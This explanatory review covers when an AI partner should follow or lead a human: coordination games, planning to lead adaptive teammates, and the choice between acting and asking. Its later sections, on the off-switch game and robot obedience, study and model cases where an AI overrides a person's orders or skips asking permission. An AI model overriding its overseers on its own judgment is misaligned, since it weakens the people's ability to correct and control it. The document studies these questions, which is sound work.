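# When an AI partner should follow the human and when it should lead

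## What following and leading mean when a person and an AI work together

An AI system that shares a task with a person follows when it fits in with what the person is already doing, and leads when it commits to a different plan first and counts on the person to adopt it.

The choice between following and leading arises when a person and an AI have to settle on the same plan. For example, a person and an AI cooking together may be able to make either of two dishes, each of which needs work from both cooks, so they score only if they choose the same one. They score nothing if each insists on a different dish, or if both give way at the same moment and switch to the other's dish. The same problem arises when a robot passes a tool to a mechanic or a language model helps someone plan a project, though the options there are often harder to identify.

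### Four matters that can come apart

In everyday speech, the leader of a pair is the one who chooses the method, acts first, makes the suggestions and has the final say. A person and an AI can divide these roles between them.

The method is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways for partners to do a task together, which succeeds only if both use it. Each dish in the kitchen is a convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of driving on the right, a convention that lets the drivers who share it avoid collisions without knowing where anyone else is headed. Strictly speaking, following and leading concern whose convention the pair uses. Timing concerns who acts first. Initiative is acting or proposing something without a request from the partner. Deference is leaving a decision to the partner, or accepting the partner's choice over one's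 own, and it concerns who makes the final decision.

An AI can act first and still adopt its partner's convention. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an AI cook for a kitchen with three recipes, where both cooks had to make the same one. In one version, each simulated partner could make only some of the recipes, and the AI could not see directly which. It learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it, as a kind of query. The partner fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps when it could make that recipe, and 29 when it could not. The AI committed to a recipe before its partner in 88% of episodes, but when its ingredient was wrong, it switched to the partner's recipe 61% of the time. Only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded, but none of those without one did.

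In ordinary conversation, one person can propose an action while another decides whether to take it. Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, give the example of a student who wants to take a language-processing course to meet a requirement and asks an adviser who teaches it. The adviser might just name the teacher, or she might point out that the student lacks a prerequisite, and perhaps also propose a different course. Chu-Carroll and Brown call leading the conversation "dialogue initiative" and proposing actions "task initiative", so an adviser who only points out the problem has dialogue initiative but not task initiative. In a set of railway-planning conversations, different partners held the two kinds of initiative in about 27% of turns, though this figure is rough because the people who labelled the turns often disagreed about task initiative.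 In the advising example, the student still decides whether to register, even if the adviser proposed the course.

The person and the AI can each have the final say over a different part of a decision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, gave a language model and a person one avatar each in a maze, with one move per team turn and the shared aim of getting either avatar to the target quickly. On each turn, the model moves its own avatar, hands the move to the person with a recommended direction, or hands it over without one. If the model recommends left, the person can still go right, but the person cannot take a turn that the model has not handed over, so the model decides who moves and the person decides where the human avatar goes. Across 480 games, with four of the paper's authors as the human players, no model opened by handing over the move without a recommendation.

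### Partners, and how researchers test with them

Whether an AI should follow or lead depends on its partner's strategy. A best response is the strategy that scores highest with that partner. If J(π, π′) is the average total score when one player uses strategy π and the other uses π′, the best response to π′ is the π that maximizes J(π, π′).

Following the person can differ from following the ideal plan for the pair. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a kitchen where the person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the pair would do best if the person fetched the onion and the AI served the soup. But the person is visibly going for a plate. An AI built to assume that people follow the ideal plan heads for a plate too, and nobody fills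 the pot. It would do better to add the onion itself and let the person serve.

A fixed-convention partner keeps to one convention whatever the other does, so the best response is to follow. An adaptive partner changes convention in response to what the other does, so the AI can steer, which means acting to move the partner from one convention to another. Real teams contain both kinds. Sriraman and colleagues describe a chef who joins a kitchen where most of the cooks can chop and sauté but only some can handle a specialised tool. The newcomer can take up the existing division of work, or reassign the tasks and hope that the others adjust. Whether reassigning the tasks is wise depends on what the other cooks can do, which the newcomer does not yet know.

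Researchers often train an agent by self-play, pairing it with copies of itself, and test it by cross-play, pairing it with partners it did not train with. The two scores can differ greatly. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever, except that one lever is worth only 0.9. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine full-value levers and scores 1 every time. If a separately trained pair has settled on a different lever, a player from one pair scores nothing with a player from the other. Strangers who guess among the nine full-value levers match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do far better to choose the 0.9 lever, which is worth slightly less but is the only one they can both identify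 without agreeing in advance.

Two research problems have come out of this difficulty, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without first agreeing on a strategy. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list two further conditions. The agent cannot reprogram its teammates, but it may influence them through its actions. All of them also share a common objective, though they may have private aims as well. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner from the first meeting, with no joint training. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every player receives an identical reward.

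The boundary is not firm, because Hu and colleagues had in mind strategies fixed before the partners meet, while later work also counts agents that settle on a convention during play. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, add that people who have never trained together often agree on conventions in advance, as when strangers in a pickup football game decide who will go in goal. The usual definition leaves out such agreements.

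### Three common test tasks

Overcooked is a cooking video game, and Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research. Each player moves a cook around a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. Of the five original layouts, one is so cramped that the cooks easily collide. In another, neither cook can serve a soup alone, and in a third, passing onions over a counter works better than carrying them around. The game tests whose convention the pair uses and who acts first. The cooks cannot talk, so they can make proposals only by moving, and neither has a veto.

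Poor cross-play in the original game is weaker evidence of clashing conventions than it looks. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that self-play agents in the counter-passing layout averaged 163 points in self-play and 59 in cross-play. When they trained new agents, still by self-play but starting the practice games from a wider range of situations, the cross-play average rose to 140. Much of the original gap arose because the agents played badly in unfamiliar positions.

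Gessler and colleagues therefore built a harder version with hidden information, including layouts where the partners must work out a convention as they play. On one of these layouts, standard self-play agents scored 194 in self-play and −30 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues had language models write the cooks' strategies as computer programs, and the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote scored 231 in self-play and 218 in cross-play. Both cross-play scores come from pairing separate runs of the same method. Chirra and colleagues consider this test necessary but not sufficient for assessing coordination with strangers.

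Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Under the rules described in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one each turn. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. This uses up one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card wins one back. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. Otherwise the team earns a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

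Hanabi allows too few hints to describe every card in full, so players read more into a hint than its literal content. Someone who hears that a single card is red may play it at once, reasoning that the partner had no other cause to mention it. This works only if both players interpret the hint the same way. AI agents that trained together have developed stranger conventions. In one case that Carroll and colleagues cite, "red" or "yellow" came to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. Hanabi mainly tests whose convention the pair uses. It teaches researchers little about who acts first, because the rules fix the order of turns. It also separates proposing from deciding in a small way, since one player hints and the other chooses whether to play the card.

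In a robot handover, a giver passes an object to a receiver. *Object Handovers* (Ortenzi, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) divides it into a preparatory phase, in which the two settle what will change hands, when and where, and a physical exchange, which runs from the receiver's first touch to the giver's release. Either side can start it. The receiver does when a mechanic under a car asks for a tool, and the giver does when a chef holds out a utensil so that the sous chef will stir the sauce. In the mechanic's case, the receiver asks but the giver moves first, so a handover tests both who proposes and who acts first. It also tests who sets the pace, which Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015) studied in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* by comparing proactive, reactive and adaptive robots. None of the three tasks does much to test who has the final say over a whole plan.

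### When trying the better dish pays

If we add scores to the two-dish example, the pair earns 20 points a round when both choose the person's usual dish, 30 when both choose the other dish, and 0 when they choose different dishes. Over ten rounds, an AI that always follows earns the pair 10 × 20 = 200 points.

Suppose that the AI makes the better dish for the first two rounds to find out whether the person will change. This is a probe, a brief departure from the partner's convention to learn whether the partner will adapt. The pair scores nothing in those two rounds. If the person then switches, the remaining eight rounds earn 8 × 30 = 240. If the person does not switch and the AI gives way, they earn 8 × 20 = 160. With p as the chance that the person switches, the expected total is

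240p + 160(1 − p) = 160 + 80p,

which exceeds 200 when p is above one half.

Over twenty rounds, following earns 400, a successful probe 540 and a failed one 360. The probe is now worth making when p exceeds 40/180, or about 22%. The two lost rounds forfeit the same amount as before, but more rounds remain in which to enjoy the better dish. For a game of N rounds, the threshold is 4/(N − 2). It reaches 1 at six rounds, so a two-round probe can never earn more than following in a game that short or shorter.

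Much of this depends on the AI's willingness to give way. If it kept making the better dish and the person did not switch, the pair would earn nothing. With a probability p that the person switches, the expected total over ten rounds would be 240p, so p would have to exceed 83% for leading to beat following. In a matching game, Sriraman and colleagues found that training can produce agents that probe and then give way.

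The arithmetic depends on both cooks wanting the same score and knowing what it is, and real tasks often don't meet these conditions. Overcooked and Hanabi give all players the same score by design, but a person may care about something the score omits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and sets out to make tomato soup, although onion soup takes fewer moves. An AI whose training partners all pursued the standard score spoils the tomato soup. Although tomato soup was the wrong choice by the game's score, the person wanted it, so from their point of view the AI made the mistake.

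The example also assumes that the AI is right about which dish is better. Suppose the other dish really earns 15 a round. If the person goes along with the AI, the ten-round total is 8 × 15 = 120, compared with 160 if they refuse. The more readily people switch, the more they lose when the AI is wrong.

The cooking game makes two simplifications that would matter more in a workplace. First, the person's response is clear after two rounds. In practice, the person might switch just as the AI gives up, and they would again choose different dishes. Second, the cooks can't speak. If they could, the AI could ask whether the person would like to try the other dish instead of losing 40 points to find out.

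## Theory: leading a partner who adapts

In the two-dish example, the AI had to guess how likely the person was to switch. If it knew how the person would react to each move, it could plan all its moves toward the better dish in advance. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) shows how to do this planning with a simple kind of partner.

In this model, two agents play the same game many times. They cannot talk, and they always receive the same payoff. One agent, the planner, chooses its moves with later rounds in mind. Its teammate assumes the planner will keep playing as it has recently, and plays the best response to that. The planner knows how its teammate chooses moves.

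### Taking a loss to reach a better plan

One of the paper's games has these payoffs:

| | Teammate plays b0 | Teammate plays b1 | Teammate plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner plays a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **Planner plays a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **Planner plays a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair starts at a0 and b0, which earns 25 a round. They would earn 40 at a2 and b2, but the teammate won't switch to b2 first, because b2 earns nothing while the planner stays at a0.

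Suppose the teammate responds only to the planner's previous move, answering a0 with b0, a1 with b1 and a2 with b2. If the planner goes straight from a0 to a2, the teammate still plays b0 in that round, so the pair earns 0, then 40 in every later round. If the planner plays a1 first, the pair earns 10 in that round. In the next round, the planner plays a2 while the teammate answers a1 with b1, and the pair earns 33. After that, the pair earns 40 in every round.

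Stone and colleagues define the cost of a route as the total number of points by which its rounds fall short of 40, counting the starting round. The direct route has a cost of 15 + 40 = 55, and the route through a1 has a cost of 15 + 30 + 7 = 52, so the planner should take the longer one. Both routes earn less than staying at a0 at first, but over the three rounds after the start, staying earns 75 points, the direct route 80 and the route through a1 83. Over only two rounds, staying would earn the most, and the model assumes that the game lasts long enough for switching to earn more points. If the teammate never adapted, the planner should stay at a0.

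The teammate moves to b2 only because it shares the planner's 40-point payoff. A person who disliked b2 might not move there.

### Finding the best route

The planner can find the cheapest route by working backwards. Let M(a, b) be the payoff when the planner plays a and the teammate plays b, BR(a) the teammate's best response to a, and C(a, b) the lowest total cost from that point on. Then

C(a, b) = 40 − M(a, b) + the smallest C(a′, BR(a)) over the planner's next moves a′.

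The cost is 0 at (a2, b2) and 7 at (a2, b1), so it is 30 + 7 = 37 at (a1, b0). It is 40 at (a2, b0). From the starting point, the planner can move to either (a1, b0) or (a2, b0), and moving to (a1, b0) gives the lower total, 15 + 37 = 52.

The paper's algorithm applies this rule to routes of one step, then two, and so on. It can stop early because the best route never needs to repeat a move, since the planner could skip the steps in between. If each player has d possible moves, the running time grows with d³. Stone and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games of each size to see how often a gradual route is worth taking. Of the 1,000 games with three moves per player, 44 had at least one starting point from which the planner should not jump straight to the best action. With ten moves per player, 928 did.

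A longer memory makes the teammate slower to switch actions and can change which route is best. Suppose the teammate expects the planner to play each move as often as it did in its last three moves, so that after one a2 and two a0s it expects a2 a third of the time. On the direct route, the planner must now play a2 twice before the teammate leaves b0, for a cost of 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the other route, the planner must play a1 twice and then a2 three times, for a cost of 15 + 60 + 21 = 96, so the direct route now has the slightly lower cost. (The paper prints 106 for the second route, but its own definition of cost gives 96.)

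The planner also must track many more histories. In 30 seconds on a 2009 laptop, the algorithm could solve a game with 60 moves per player when the teammate remembered one move, but only a game with four moves per player when the teammate remembered five. Agmon and Stone (2012) later proved in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* that the problem is NP-hard when the memory can grow with the game, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

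If the teammate sometimes moves at random, the planner has to consider every payoff its own move might lead to, not only the one it is aiming for. In one four-by-four game, the best joint action has a payoff of 100 and another has a payoff of 99, but the planner's move for the 99 does better when the teammate moves at random. The planner should aim for the 100 if the teammate moves at random 30% of the time, and for the 99 if it does so 40% of the time.

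### Several teammates

With one teammate of this kind, the planner can always reach the best joint action. Agmon and Stone showed that with two, it sometimes can't. In their example, the planner's better move earns the team 8 if neither teammate switches actions, 4 or 6 if only one does, and 20 if both do. Each teammate expects the other not to switch, so neither does, whatever the planner does. The planner can therefore raise the payoff from the initial 5 to 8, but not to 20.

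The planner then aims for the best cycle it can reach, meaning the repeating sequence of joint actions with the highest average payoff. Agmon and Stone draw each joint action as a point, with arrows to the joint actions that could follow it. They search for the best cycle the team can reach from its starting point, then for the path into it that loses the least payoff. Teammates' having a longer memory can help or hurt. In one of Agmon and Stone's games, the team can reach the best joint action only if the teammates remember two moves instead of one, and in another, only if they remember one instead of two.

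All this assumes that the planner knows what its teammates are like. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Leading Ad Hoc Teams*, Agmon, Barrett and Stone (2014) studied a planner that doesn't know whether a teammate is a best responder or another planner. In a team of two, a wrong guess loses some points, but the team can still reach the best joint action. In a team of four, the damage can be permanent. In their example, the planner mistakes another planner for a best responder, and the two start with halves of different plans. This pushes the other two teammates into a loop that neither planner can break, and the team averages 3.5 points a round instead of the 20 it could have had.

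The team can lose arbitrarily more than it still earns, because the payoffs outside the best cycle can be arbitrarily close to zero. In 10 million random games with four agents and three moves each, however, this mistake kept the team from its best cycle in only 88. The opposite mistake, taking a best responder for a planner, did so in 27,618.

Agmon and colleagues' remedy is to weigh how likely each type of teammate is before making any move that the team cannot undo. If the teammate of unknown type in their example has an 80% chance of being a planner, the move that suits a planner has an expected long-run payoff of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 16.7, compared with 6.8 for the other move. With four possible types, this method reduced the number of failures from 27,618 to 9,709.

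### When both sides switch, or both wait

C and D get stuck because they adapt to each other at the same time. At one point in their loop the team earns 1, and either of them could raise that to 10 by switching alone. But both switch, so the team earns 6. Either could now raise that to 10 by switching alone, so both switch back.

The same thing can happen to a pair. If each cook in the two-dish kitchen makes whatever the other made last, and they begin with different dishes, they swap dishes in every round and never score. They also fail if each waits to see what the other will make, because neither starts. Biswas and colleagues saw signs of this when they took agents trained with fixed partners and paired them with new partners that had learned to wait. The agents committed first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, and deadlocks followed.

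The cooks can break the cycle of swapping by choosing at random whether to switch. If each switches with probability one half after a mismatch, exactly one of them switches half the time, so they need two rounds on average to match. If one stays put and the other follows, they need only one round. These roles also end the waiting. But strangers have no agreed way to decide who stays and who follows.

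### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning method lets an AI learn from experience how its partner adapts, and then choose its role, reliably with every possible partner.

Leading is difficult when a partner never forgives a wrong move. Suppose Alice has two moves, and the pair scores 2 points a round if Bob matches hers. One possible Bob matches her first move for as long as she plays it, but if she ever plays her second, he switches permanently to a safe option that scores 1. Another possible Bob behaves the same way with the two moves swapped. Alice cannot find out which Bob she has without risking a permanent drop to 1 point a round. Her best strategy is to pick a move by coin toss and stick with it, for an average of 1.5.

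Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out partners who hold grudges. They require that if Alice settles on one move for good, her long-run average payoff depends only on that move, whatever happened before. The impossibility result still holds. In their proof, Bob knows Alice's learning method, and the two play a game with N moves in which they earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Alice always settles on one move eventually. Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled, then responds only to the move she was least likely to choose. She probably never finds it, and earns about 1/N a round when she could have earned 1.

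Suppose instead that Alice never stops experimenting. Bob can predict how long she is likely to stay with her current move, and he plays at random until after that point. He would match any move she stayed with a little longer, but she switches each time before she can find this out.

Mixing the two approaches does not avoid this problem. Whatever method Alice uses, there is some forgiving Bob with whom she loses at least about ½ × ((N − 2)/N)² per round compared with the best fixed move, where N is the number of moves. This bound is 0.32 with ten moves and approaches one half as N grows.

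This is a worst case, in which the game never ends and Bob is designed to defeat one particular learner. For some learners, no computer program could carry out his strategy. The paper leaves open whether a learner could succeed with every forgiving partner that a computer could run. But the underlying difficulty is plausible. If Bob responds to Alice's whole history, not just her last few moves, he will need to see more than 1,000 rounds of a new move to outweigh 1,000 rounds of an old one. A learner that tries each option for a fixed period would give up on him too soon.

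### Putting the two sides in order

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest limiting how Bob reasons by using a hierarchy of players. Players at the lowest level keep to a fixed strategy, players one level up adapt to fixed strategies, and players above them reason about how others adapt. The hierarchy excludes a Bob designed to frustrate Alice unless his behaviour is a sensible response to some partner he might expect to meet. It also removes the symmetry that traps the two cooks, since one side adapts and the other plans around that adaptation.

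Loftin and Oliehoek proved no guarantee for this idea and left it to future work. Biswas and colleagues later built their training method on it and got good results in simulation and with people, but these results don't guarantee that the method will work with every partner.

Another approach is to follow first and lead later. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) consider an AI that joins a group whose members already cooperate well. The players can have different, private payoffs, and the AI's success depends on how well its partner does. Even so, a newcomer with no information may fail, because the group might begin each game with a sequence of moves that works like a password.

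The AI therefore studies records of the group's games. It copies a member for the first few rounds, long enough to learn what the partner wants and reach a good arrangement. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best response leaves the partner about as well off as that arrangement did. The paper calls this second stage "coercive" because the partner does best by going along.

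The AI needs far less data if it copies for only a few rounds. In the paper's bound, the number of recorded games needed grows with N^(2(t+1)), where N is the number of moves and t is the number of rounds the AI copies. With two moves, that factor is 4,096 for five rounds and about 5 × 10³⁰ for fifty. The method also requires records that include each player's private preferences and a partner who keeps adjusting sensibly to whatever the AI does, and both requirements are hard to meet with people.

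### When one partner knows the goal

Knowledge can also determine who leads. *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulated two agents in a small maze who had to press the same button, red or blue. Each agent watched the other's movements and updated its belief about which button they were both heading for.

In one simulation, only the leader knew the right button. It could take a three-move path through the middle, which didn't reveal the button until the last move, or a five-move path around the edge, which indicated the button from the start. The agents scored each path on how well it served the goal and how much uncertainty it removed. Early on, the leader usually took the longer path. As the follower became more certain of the goal over repeated trials, the leader chose the shorter path more often, and by about the tenth trial it was more likely to choose that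 path than the longer one. When the researchers removed the reward for reducing uncertainty from the score, the leader took the longer path less often and the pair's success rate rose more slowly.

As with the detour through a1, a leader who takes the longer path accepts a loss now for a better joint result. But this follower has to work out what the leader intends, whereas Stone and colleagues' teammate only has to respond to what the planner did.

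Leadership could also emerge without any difference in knowledge. When neither agent knew the goal and either button would work, the pair usually settled on one by chance and kept to it. When the researchers stopped the agents from inferring goals from movement, the agents kept switching between buttons, even though they still learned after each trial whether they had succeeded. Even with inference, the pair often failed for a trial or more after the researchers changed one agent's belief partway through, because the two agents held strong, opposite beliefs and each acted on its own.

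### Do people respond like the model's teammate?

Stone and colleagues chose their teammate's rule because it is simple and widely studied, and did not test it on people. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, also make an assumption, which they consider realistic, that people form a picture of a partner from past behaviour and respond to it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes robots that used bounded-memory and best-response models of people while working with human subjects. Success in such work shows that a model is good enough for planning in those tasks, but a person could switch when the model predicts and still do so for a different reason than the model assumes.

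The payoff table above suggests a way to tell a best responder who remembers three moves from a person who simply goes along with any move they have seen twice in a row. On the direct route, both switch to b2 after the planner has played a2 twice. On the route through a1, the person again switches after two a2s, but the best responder waits for a third.

People may depart from the rule in both directions. They infer intentions from actions, as Hanabi players do from a single hint. Maisto and colleagues' leader behaved much like the people in an earlier experiment with the same kind of maze, who tended to take the short path only when they thought their partner had little doubt left. Taking a longer path makes sense only if partners can recognise a goal from a half-finished movement, and someone who can do that may switch sooner than the model predicts. A person with their own reasons for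 preferring the current plan may switch much later, or never.

The main risk for the planner is that the person switches late. On the direct route, each round in which the person stays at b0 loses the pair 25 points compared with leaving things alone, and each round after the switch gains only 15. If the person takes three rounds to switch, the pair loses 75 points and needs five more rounds to recover them. A planner that is unsure of its partner therefore needs to decide in advance when to give up, as with the two-dish probe.

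## Theory: when to defer to a person's judgement

In Stone and colleagues' work, the best joint action is known, so the planner only has to work out how to get its teammate to take part in it. When an AI works with a person, it is often unclear which outcome the person would prefer. If a cook reaches for the tomatoes when onion soup would be quicker, the cook may want tomato soup or may have made a mistake. The AI can act on its best guess, ask, or leave the decision to the cook.

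### When to act without a request

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), examined this choice with LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When a user opened a message, it estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It could then open the calendar, ask the user or do nothing.

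Let p be the probability that the user has the goal. Let b be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, if the user has the goal, and d the loss from acting if the user does not. The expected value of acting is then

pb − (1 − p)d,

which is positive when p exceeds d/(d + b).

Suppose that opening the calendar at the right moment saves the user 10 seconds, while opening it at the wrong moment wastes 30, because the user has to close it and find their place again. LookOut should act only if p is above 30/40, or 75%. Horvitz points out that the threshold changes with the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted calendar would waste 90 seconds, the threshold rises to 90%. If the user is in a rush and help is worth 30 seconds instead of 10, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

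LookOut can also ask the user. If a question delays the user by 4 seconds and always gets a correct answer, asking saves an expected 10p − 4 seconds, which is better than doing nothing when p is above 40%. Acting is better than asking when the expected delay from an unwanted calendar, 30(1 − p) seconds, is less than 4 seconds, which happens when p is above about 87%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 40%, ask between 40% and 87%, and act above that. The range in which asking is best shrinks as questions become more disruptive, and it disappears if a question delays the user by more than 7.5 seconds.

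LookOut also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because users took longer to read them. Users could also set the two thresholds to control how much initiative the program took. Horvitz reports no comparison of how well people worked with and without these thresholds, and the rule depends on accurate estimates of p, b and d. Language-model agents also have to choose between asking and acting, often with goals that are much harder to list than "open the calendar".

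### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

LookOut asks in order to learn what the user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why a machine might let a person overrule it. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know how much utility, U, an action would bring. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to both of them, and switching off is worth 0.

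Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance Alice will accept, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

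Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is confident. For example, if Rob thinks the hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

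But a gain of 0.5 is very small. The game includes no penalty for taking up Alice's attention, and if asking her a question subtracted even 1, Rob should book the hotel without asking.

Alice's mistakes also reduce the gain from asking. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. In the first example, asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e, which is more than 10 if e is below about 31%. In the second, it is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is more than 40 only if e is below about 1.2%. When Rob is already confident that Alice would like the hotel, she has to be almost infallible for her answer to be worth having. The arithmetic is the same if Alice never errs but Rob sometimes mishears her, which is one of Neth's reasons for doubting that such a machine would always defer.

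Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice would accept a hotel worth 10 to her 73% of the time and one worth 30 about 95% of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the best alternative by

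σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's answer depends strongly on what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random. With a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool, the second term wins. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler who pressed an off switch would tell it almost nothing.

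In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Neth adds that the basic result covers only machines that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might choose not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

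### Why a machine might disobey

In the off-switch game, the person judges a single action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders and decides whether to obey each one. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot can obey literally, or it can use all the orders so far to estimate the person's preferences and choose the action that best serves them.

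Suppose Alice has picked a quiet hotel on nineteen trips, and on the twentieth she picks one above a nightclub. An obedient assistant books it. An assistant that infers her preferences may conclude that she probably didn't notice the nightclub, and book somewhere quieter.

In the model, each action has a set of features, such as price and noise, and the person gives each feature a weight. The robot estimates the weights from the person's orders. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's assumptions about the person are correct, the best robot that estimates weights this way never does worse on average than one that always obeys. This best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. In simulations, the robot obeyed less often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. When people made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying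 them, but it took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative.

This advantage can reverse when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Alice might have chosen the hotel above the nightclub because it has step-free access, a feature missing from Rob's model. Rob would then overrule a sensible choice, and seeing more of her bookings would not help Rob learn why she made it. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than literal obedience. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than literal obedience. Designers should therefore err towards including too many features rather than too few.

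Misjudging how often the person errs is less serious. If the robot chooses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, it takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes. Such a robot also obeys a first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one. Milli and colleagues used this fact to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders, checks whether its model could explain each one on its own, and keeps obeying if the model often can't. This improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't. The check would not catch Rob's mistake, though, because a liking for noise could explain Alice's choice just as well as a need for step-free access.

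### What decides between deferring and disobeying

The off-switch game and the result from Milli and colleagues are consistent, although the first gives the machine a reason to defer and the second gives it a reason to disobey. Both assume that the machine's only goal is the person's good, and in both it should defer completely to someone who never makes mistakes. With anyone else, the machine has to weigh what it could still learn from the person's decision against the chance that the decision is a mistake. Rob can learn a lot from Alice's answer about the first hotel, but less from her answer about the twentieth, when it already has nineteen bookings to go on.

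A machine that keeps learning therefore has less and less reason to defer, which is fine only if it is learning about the right things. If its model leaves out something the person cares about, it can become confident in a wrong answer and have no reason to ask. So the completeness of the model matters more than the person's error rate. Milli and colleagues recommend leaning towards obedience for now, because models of human preferences are almost certainly incomplete. This is good advice in the example of Alice's hotel, but not in the example of the toddler and the off switch.

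Milli and colleagues' robot also has only two options, to obey or to disobey. But Rob could mention the nightclub and ask whether Alice still wants the room. By Horvitz's reasoning, asking is worth a few seconds of her time unless Rob is almost sure of the answer.

### When each side knows something different

Even a person who never errs may lack information that the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of someone who wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. Only the AI knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

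| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1** | 3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2** | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks for permission but cannot say which code it has, the person should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, and the average would be 2.

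Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, the pair loses nothing by letting that side decide. When neither side knows everything the other knows, there is no simple rule. Giving the person more information can even mean that the AI should defer less often.

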